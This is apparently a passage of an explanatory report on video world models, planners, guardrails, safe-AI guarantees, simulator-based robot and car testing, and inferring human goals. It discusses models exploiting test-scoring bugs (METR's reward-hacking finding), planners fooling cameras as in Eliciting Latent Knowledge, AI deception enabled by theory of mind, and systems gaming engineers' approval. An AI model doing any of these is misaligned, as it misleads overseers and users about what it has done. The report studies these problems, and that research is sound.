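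A model that is accurate on average can still lead a planner to choose a bad plan. The planner chooses the plan with the best predicted score, and that score may be high because the plan is good or because the model has overestimated it.

Suppose the true values of the possible plans are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors are independent of those values and equally large. On average, the plan with the highest predicted value turns out like this:

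| Plans considered | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. Searching more widely still helps here, because the true value of the winner rises too.

Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value can be worse than choosing at random if the model is less reliable about some plans than others. Suppose 900 plans are of a familiar kind, with a true value of 10 and a typical error of 1. Another 100 are unfamiliar, with a true value of 8 and a typical error of 4. The best familiar plan will have a predicted value of about 13, and the best unfamiliar one about 18. The planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan and get 8, while a random choice would get 9.8 on average.

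Assran and colleagues limit each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger movements are unusual for the model. This restricts the search to plans whose outcomes the model predicts relatively well, but it still makes mistakes within that limit. In one reaching task, the correct movement was about 10 centimetres, but the energy was lowest at about 5. The robot can correct an error like that with its next movement, but it can't undo some others, such as dropping a cup and breaking it.

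Their success rates do not show how many failures came from plans that the model overrated. V-JEPA's weak sensitivity to solidity suggests one possible cause of such failures. If the predictor forecasts that a gripper can pass through a box, the planner may choose that route because it is shorter.

### Guardrails inside the planner

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed a more general version of this kind of planner. One module suggests sequences of actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores the predicted states. The system then acts on the sequence with the lowest expected cost. The designers fix part of the cost, called the intrinsic cost, and the rest is trainable. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could be high when the agent is close to a fire or wielding a dangerous tool, and low when it perceives joy in people nearby.

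Fixed cost functions meant to rule out harmful plans are often called guardrails. They are appealing because the system checks every plan against them before it acts, and further training cannot weaken them. But the cost module can only score the future that the world model predicts, and *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out that nearly all the other modules are trained networks. So even a fixed rule against hitting people's hands depends on a learned prediction of where the hands and the gripper will be.

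Such a guardrail needs a model that correctly predicts the facts in its rule, though not everything else, and accuracy matters most for the plans that the planner would otherwise rank highest. Suppose 1,000 possible plans would reach the goal faster by knocking someone's hand aside, and the model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the collision in each plan. There is then a 63 per cent chance that at least one harmful plan gets past the guardrail. If one does, the planner will choose it over slower safe plans.

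LeCun says the world model must represent several possible futures, but V-JEPA 2-AC predicts only one. If a person might or might not reach for the same block as the robot, a guardrail that checks a single forecast can miss the dangerous case.

The rule may also be wrong. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that LeCun's design could lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone solves a hard problem with the intrinsic cost. A better video model would not solve that problem, since predicting what people will do is different from specifying how the system should treat them.

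### Guarantees that depend on a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want a proof that an AI system is safe, or an upper limit on the probability that it causes harm. A planner that avoids harm in its own predictions would not be enough. Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

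The guarantee therefore depends on the world model. In a simple example, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If the verifier proves that a system is safe according to the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A robot that acts four times a second takes 14,400 steps in an hour. Guaranteeing a 99 per cent chance of an hour without a violation would require the error rate, ε, to be below about seven in ten million. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability would be practically zero, although the robot might still be safe because many errors are harmless.

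None of the benchmarks for video models measures ε. Pair accuracy is measured only on prepared videos, but the guarantee requires a limit on the model's errors in the situations a particular system will reach. A planner may choose actions that lead to the situations where the model is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no explicit world model, and Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, which would include today's video generators. Higher levels use explicit causal models that experts can audit, or models formally verified against the laws of physics.

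One objection is that the world is too complicated for such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. For example, the verifier could check a plan against a range of things a person might do, without predicting which they will do. They also argue that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit. This is a good argument for models that people can inspect, but a weak one for video generators, because their assumptions are hidden in their weights.

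### Testing robots in generated video

A simulator can be useful for testing even if its results don't support a guarantee. It may only need to show which of two robot controllers is better, or reveal a dangerous mistake that engineers can then confirm.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot data to generate what four cameras would see if the robot moved in a given way. The robot's control program, or policy, used these images to choose the next movements, and Veo generated the images that followed. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

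The researchers compared the simulator with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, covering eight versions of the policy and five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately in familiar scenes, but it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. A company could use it to help choose between two versions, but not to determine whether either fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

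They then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the best version of the policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and extra toys the least. To measure errors in ranking, the researchers used

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · 1[i and j in the wrong order]

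R_i is the real success rate in condition i, and n is the number of conditions. For each condition, the formula finds the largest difference in real success rate between that condition and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences. The result was 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this is weak evidence because there were so few kinds of change. The simulator was worse at comparing different versions of the policy on unfamiliar objects, because all the versions did badly.

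The safety tests used edited pictures of hazardous scenes. In one, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The simulated gripper touched the hand. In another, the simulated robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the researchers set up these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

This shows that the simulator can find real problems, but measuring how many it misses would require testing a representative set of scenes that looked safe in simulation. Choromanski and colleagues also report that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

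### Testing cars in generated video

In February, Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, announced a simulator based on Genie 3. The Waymo World Model generates camera images and lidar, the laser measurements that Waymo's cars use to judge distance. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout, the car's route or the behaviour of other road users, so they can simulate events that are rare or dangerous on real roads, such as a tornado or a vehicle driving the wrong way.

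Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a recording is not enough for testing because the recorded traffic doesn't react when the simulated car brakes. In a generated scene, the other drivers can react, but the model is predicting their reactions, so the test is useful only if real drivers would react similarly.

The February announcement includes many examples but no measurements of how well simulated outcomes match real ones. One intended use is to ask whether a car that gave way could safely have driven on. Nobody can check the answer directly, because the car did give way. But Waymo could hide the second half of other recordings, give the simulator the car's real movements, and compare its predictions with what happened.

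Waymo's vehicle recalls do not show how accurate its simulator is. The Chinese technology site DoNews, in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), reports a recall in May because some cars failed to avoid flooded roads and another in June because some entered closed construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. DoNews cautions against treating such recalls simply as failures of a world model. The fault may lie in how a car detects a hazard or weighs it against others. Still, Waymo's February announcement included a scene of a flooded street, so generating a hazard does not prove that the cars can handle it.

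### What if both sides of a boundary look the same?

A test is informative only if safe and unsafe systems tend to get different results. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a robot is unsafe. A safe robot passes their test 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent. If the robot passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 2 per cent. If safe and unsafe robots both pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass leaves that chance at 10 per cent, however many realistic videos the simulator produces.

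This could happen when a simulator ignores the detail that decides an outcome. For example, one robot might place cups securely near the edge of a shelf, while another leaves them hanging too far over it. If every cup in the simulator stays put, both robots will get a perfect score. If every cup near the edge falls, both will fail.

The general video generators in FlipTest often made this mistake, and two models built for robotics did no better. Luo and colleagues report that these two, VPP2 and LingBot-Video, solved only 8.0 and 6.3 per cent of pairs on average. But FlipTest did not include the Waymo simulator or the robot version of Veo. That version of Veo also has an easier task in one respect, because it receives the robot's movements as input and only has to predict their effect on the scene.

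The simulator's success at ranking policies does not rule out the problem either, because a simulator can rank policies correctly on ordinary tasks and still be wrong about the few centimetres that separate a near miss from a collision. Developers could test for this by simulating pairs of trials with the same robot movements, where a cup should only just tip over in one trial and only just stay upright in the other, and then repeating both with real objects.

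### When the footage looks right but the facts are wrong

Even a perfect prediction of camera footage might not be enough. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem using an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a planner looks for a sequence after which the diamond still appears to be there.

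A planner that evaluates plans only by their camera footage has no basis for choosing a plan that keeps thieves out over one that lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The diamond appears safe in the footage from both plans.

The predictor may still represent the theft internally, because it has to predict what the camera will show. The problem is how to train a second network, called a reporter, to use this information to report whether the diamond is really there. People can supply the right answers for ordinary cases, but a reporter could match those answers equally well by reporting what the predictor represents about the diamond or by reporting what a person watching the footage would believe. These two methods give different answers only when the footage is deceptive, and then the people supplying the answers may be deceived too. Christiano, Cotra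 and Xu did not find a training method that solves the problem in every case.

V-JEPA 2-AC's planner raises the same issue on a small scale because its goal is a picture. The energy measures how different the predicted scene looks from that picture, as represented by the encoder. A laboratory arm moving cups has little opportunity to exploit this, but a robot with more options could get a low energy by holding a photograph of the goal in front of the camera.

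Researchers can study part of this problem with current systems. They have already trained probes to read physical information from video networks that the networks' usual scores do not reveal. They could train a probe on ordinary scenes to detect whether a ball is on a shelf, then test it on scenes in which a photograph of a ball hides an empty shelf. For the test to be fair, earlier frames would have to show someone removing the ball and putting up the photograph. If the probe still reported a ball, it might have learned to read appearances, or the network might not have kept track of the ball, in which case no probe could recover that information. FlipTest suggests that the second possibility is a serious one for today's generators.

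### Do leading agents need a video model?

This matters less if the most capable AI systems do not rely on video models to decide what to do. Leading agents reason mainly in text and code. They can measure a picture or run an ordinary physics simulator, and many of their tasks, such as writing software, involve no physical prediction. Even the robot policies that Choromanski and colleagues tested in Veo turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, without planning in generated video.

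FlipTest supports this view, since an agent that wrote code to measure the picture far outperformed the video models. But Luo and colleagues report that when Gemini 4 Argon answered without tools, its accuracy fell to 38 per cent for the scenes closest to the boundary. So reasoning in text does not make an agent's physical predictions reliable unless it also measures the picture.

Measuring and simulating also take time. The agent that built a physics simulation needed about ten minutes per picture, which would be acceptable for planning a factory but too slow for avoiding a child who runs into the road. Waymo describes a separate system in its cars that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. This reduces the harm a poor simulator can do, but the checking system still has to correctly predict where the child will run.

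## Does it help alignment if a model understands people's goals?

Most of what people want from an assistant isn't stated in any rule or instruction. Suppose a woman asks a household robot to clear a table that has a half-finished jigsaw on it. Taken literally, the instruction includes the jigsaw. But a robot that had seen her work on it every evening could infer that she wants to finish it, and leave it alone or ask. The main argument for AI systems that understand goals is that they could serve aims nobody stated, and notice when they were about to thwart one.

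Writing better instructions is harder than it sounds. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Watching its owner for a day would suggest that she wants a clean floor.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

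In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function that it would maximise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard definition in 2000. The reasoning is the same as in inverse planning. In the probabilistic version, an observer who sees actions a₁, a₂ and so on in situations s₁, s₂ and so on calculates

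P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) · Π_t P(a_t | s_t, R)

R is a candidate reward function, and Π_t is the product over all the actions. In the infant experiments, the observer only had to choose between a few goals, but an assistant needs a reward function that also covers situations in which it has never seen the person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give this as one reason to learn rewards instead of copying behaviour. Another is that a copy of a person's behaviour can't do better than the person.

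### The same action, two different wishes

To calculate P(a | s, R), the observer has to assume how people choose, including how they go wrong. Suppose a woman picks cake over an apple on 88 per cent of evenings. Under the softmax rule, the probability that she picks cake is

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R_cake − R_apple)))

Two quite different people fit her behaviour:

| | R_cake − R_apple | β | P(cake) |
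|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers cake and usually picks what she prefers | +1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Prefers to eat apples but usually gives in | −1 | −2 | 0.88 |

An assistant serving the first woman would buy more cake, and one serving the second would keep cake out of sight. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the two descriptions give the same probabilities for every choice she could face if both signs are reversed everywhere.

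Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general result. They call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour a planner, and show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. They also find that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, since it needs only two extra minus signs. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that a person is perfectly rational and her only aim is to do exactly what she does.

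A realistic explanation would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, for example why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that this makes the realistic explanation more complex than the absurd ones.

The result matters for video models because they are trained only to predict, and all of these explanations predict the woman's choices equally well. A model could therefore predict people's actions perfectly without representing which actions were mistakes.

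Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. The infants who expected the ball to take the short path were apparently using one. Designers could build such assumptions into an assistant, or have it rely on what people say they want. Relying on what people say would immediately distinguish the two women, though it also requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say.

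The assumptions don't have to be exactly right. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists earlier studies in which modelling people's uncertainty or errors improved the inferred reward. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the task, the learned reward works in new settings about as well as the demonstrator does, apart from the usual estimation error. The result applies to small mistakes, but not to regularly acting against one's own preferences.

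People can also act in ways that make their goals easier to infer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52 and she works as if she were alone, she makes two paperclips, just as she would if θ were 0.95. A robot that initially considers all values of θ equally likely will then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 0.04 less to her, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

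*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that in some games of this kind, standard methods of learning from behaviour can infer people's goals only up to a limit, but that people who consider how the robot will interpret their actions can reveal their goal in a single step. Most people in internet videos are not trying to show a model what they want, though instructional videos are a partial exception. A video model therefore has to learn mainly from less informative behaviour.

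### Knowing what someone wants without wanting it for them

A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the robot shouldn't want coffee for itself. Making the robot's objective the person's reward easily fixes this. A more serious worry is that a system could know what a person wants and pursue something else. Chess players, for example, work out their opponents' plans in order to defeat them. In a planner like LeCun's, reversing the sign of one term in the cost function could turn a system that helps people reach their goals into one that obstructs them, without changing what its world model has learned about people.

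Language models have already failed to pursue user goals that they understood. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code of test tasks instead of solving the tasks. The models could tell that users would not want this, and they disavowed such strategies when asked.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' answer is to define the problem so that the gap can't arise. In their cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the robot receive the same reward, R, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. In the simplest case, where the robot makes one final choice, it picks the action a that maximises

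average of R(s, a; θ), given what it has seen the person do

A robot with this objective can only gain from a better model of the person. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that we could program in the right reward if we could describe it, so AI systems are misaligned only because they lack information. METR's examples are evidence against that assumption for today's trained models, because the models had the relevant information and cheated anyway. The formal definition specifies what a helpful system would maximise, but doesn't provide a way to train a neural network to maximise it.

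Understanding goals is still useful, because a system that is trying to help can do harm if it is wrong about what people want. But a system can understand what people want and not try to help them. A separate model of people's goals might also serve as a check by flagging another system's plans when they would thwart someone, though that system could then find plans that the model misjudges.

### Should some systems know less about people?

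Understanding people's goals can help an assistant mislead them as well as help them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that to deceive someone deliberately, a system has to represent the false belief that person will form and treat it as a step in its plan. It reports that GPT-4 could already carry out deceptive strategies in tests where an older model failed even in simple scenarios. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists the ability to model other minds among the preconditions for deception, but notes that this ability also supports prediction and coordination.

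*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a task that turns the classic false-belief story into a planning problem. The player has to give characters particular beliefs, but can only move people and objects. In a practice level, the player moves Olivia and a laptop to the break room, sends Olivia to the cafeteria, and then moves the laptop to the reception, so Olivia still thinks the laptop is in the break room. Someone needs to know what Olivia saw whether they want to predict where she will look for the laptop or deceive her into looking in a place they choose.

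Some safety researchers have therefore proposed developing advanced AI that models people as little as possible. One of their arguments is that people may find it harder to check the work of a system that understands them. Suppose half of a system's bridge designs are sound, and engineers approve 95 per cent of the sound designs and 20 per cent of the faulty ones. An approved design then has an 83 per cent chance of being sound. If the system has learned what engineers look for, and aims to win their approval instead of designing good bridges, they might approve 80 per cent of the faulty designs. An approved design would then have only a 54 per cent chance of being sound. A simple bug, such as one that reverses the sign of the objective, could also do more damage in a system that knows what people value.

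The main reply is that a system without a model of people would be much less useful. People give vague instructions, and interpreting them requires knowing what people usually mean. Human feedback also teaches a system about the people who give it, so developers who wanted to keep that knowledge out would have to give up a common way of overseeing AI. Language models largely can't avoid learning about people, since they learn from text that people wrote about themselves and each other.

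Keeping a model from learning about people's goals is more realistic for video models. Developers could train a simulator of falling boxes or flowing liquids on footage without people, and it would lose little that it needs. But a driving simulator has to predict pedestrians, and a household robot has to work among people, so both need some model of what people will do. In those cases, it is more useful to ask what goals the system uses this knowledge to pursue, and whether anyone can check.

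### A robot that assumes people know what it sees

A robot can misunderstand people's goals even if it is trying to help and can predict their actions well. Suppose Mara keeps regular coffee in a blue jar and decaf in a white one. While she is out, a housemate swaps the contents, and the robot's camera records the swap. Mara comes home wanting regular coffee and uses the blue jar, which now holds decaf. She doesn't taste the difference, so she does the same the next morning.

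Suppose the robot initially gives a 10 per cent chance that Mara wants decaf, and expects her to choose the jar that she thinks contains what she wants 95 per cent of the time. Its conclusion depends on what it assumes she knows:

| The robot assumes that Mara | Chance she wants decaf, after one morning | After two mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the swap | 68% | 98% |
| Does not know about the swap | 0.6% | 0.03% |

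If the robot assumes that Mara knows what its camera saw, it will conclude that she wants decaf and may start ordering it. Each morning it watches her, it will become more confident in this wrong answer. This is a practical case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since "wants decaf and knows the facts" and "wants regular and is mistaken" both predict that she will take the blue jar. But here the robot has evidence to tell them apart, because it saw that she was out when the housemate swapped the coffee. It could also tell her about the swap and see which jar she takes next.

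No published study appears to have tested whether a robot built on a video model makes this mistake. *MindWorldBench* suggests that one might, because it describes video models whose characters act on the facts instead of their own beliefs. A robot that used such a model to infer people's goals from their actions would misread Mara.

There is more evidence on household assistants that use vision-language models. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) connected such models to simulated homes, where they had to watch continuously and help only when someone needed it. In one episode, David looks for an apple where he thinks it is, but it is in the refrigerator. The robot should do nothing while his false belief does no harm, and bring him the apple once that belief keeps him from finding it.

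GPT-5.4 completed 3.8 per cent of the tasks, the most of any model tested without extra structure. It failed mainly by doing nothing, and acted at the right time in only 10.6 per cent of the episodes where someone needed help. Its low score was therefore due more to not recognising when to act and what to do than to misreading what people wanted. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Zhang and colleagues then built a system around a table that lists where each object is and, separately, where each person thinks it is. The system completed 14.4 per cent of the tasks with the table and none without it. This fits the idea that an assistant needs to keep facts and beliefs apart, but the evidence is limited because the rest of the system was designed to use the table. Without the table, the part that triggers an action failed to do so in 76 per cent of the cases that required one. A system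 designed without a table might have done better.

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a similar approach for a robot that moves around a real building. The robot keeps a map of where objects are and an estimate of where a person thinks they are. When an object's two positions differ by more than a set distance, the robot uses a small language model to pick out whether the difference matters for what the person is doing, and tells the person if it does. This would help someone looking for an apple that has been moved, but it might not help Mara, because both jars are where she thinks they are and only their contents have changed.

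A model can misread a person's goal even when no one holds a false belief. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested on MindPower sometimes guessed a goal from the kind of room instead of from what the person was doing, and a record of people's beliefs would not help with that error.

### Does video add anything to what language models know?

Language models are trained on many descriptions of what people want and why, and systems that infer intentions from video often rely on this knowledge. In *IntentQA* (2026), the system that set the record on the benchmark gives a language model such as GPT-4 captions of the video and another model's confidence in each possible answer. *IntentVLM* (2026) uses one video-language model to propose several intentions for a person that a robot is watching, and a second to choose between them. Neither system shows what a network could learn about goals from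 video alone.

*EgoToM* (2025) compared video and text more directly, using multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of everyday activities. Models that received the video did about as well as models that received a written narration of it. But someone had to watch each video to write the narration, so the text already contained a person's interpretation of the scene. With either video or text, the models were much better at identifying goals than beliefs or next actions, on which even the best scores were little more than 50 per cent.

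The best evidence that video can add something comes from a study of how people see social interactions. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, showed 245 people sets of three short clips, each with two people interacting, and asked which was the odd one out. They used the answers to measure how similar people find any two clips, then compared this with the similarities inside various networks using a squared correlation, R². The judgements vary, so even a perfect model could be expected to reach only about 0.21.

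| | R² |
|---|---|
| Language model, given a one-sentence caption of each clip | 0.134 |
| Best video model without extra training (X3D-M) | 0.124 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, large version, without extra training | 0.086 |
| V-JEPA 2, trained further on people's judgements | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, small version, trained further on the captions' similarities | 0.123 |

Without extra training, no video model predicted people's judgements as well as the captions did. After training on judgements of 200 clips, V-JEPA 2 did better than the captions on 50 clips it had not been trained on. It can't have improved just by learning what the captions contain, since training on the captions' similarities gave a much smaller gain. In the small V-JEPA 2.1, the part of people's judgements that only the video model could explain rose only from 0.02 to 0.04. Most of what that model gained was information that the captions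 also held.

The training also helped with scenes that looked nothing like the clips. Garcia and Isik tested the small V-JEPA 2.1 on the animations of moving shapes that Ying and colleagues used to study goals. A probe classified the shapes' interactions correctly 81 per cent of the time, up from 55 per cent before the extra training. The animations have no faces, bodies or captions, so the network must have used the motion. However, the probe learned from 400 labelled animations, and classifying an interaction is easier than naming each agent's goal. In Ying and colleagues' study, people also did better on relationships, with 89 per cent correct, than on goals.

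Text probably already covers what people want in general, such as coffee in the morning. Video adds more about what a particular person is doing now, such as whether she glances at the wrong jar, whether her hand hesitates, or whether she was in the room when somebody moved her keys. An assistant built on a model that learned about people from text could get much of this from camera images. No published study appears to have tested whether learning about people's goals by predicting video makes such an assistant more helpful or safer.
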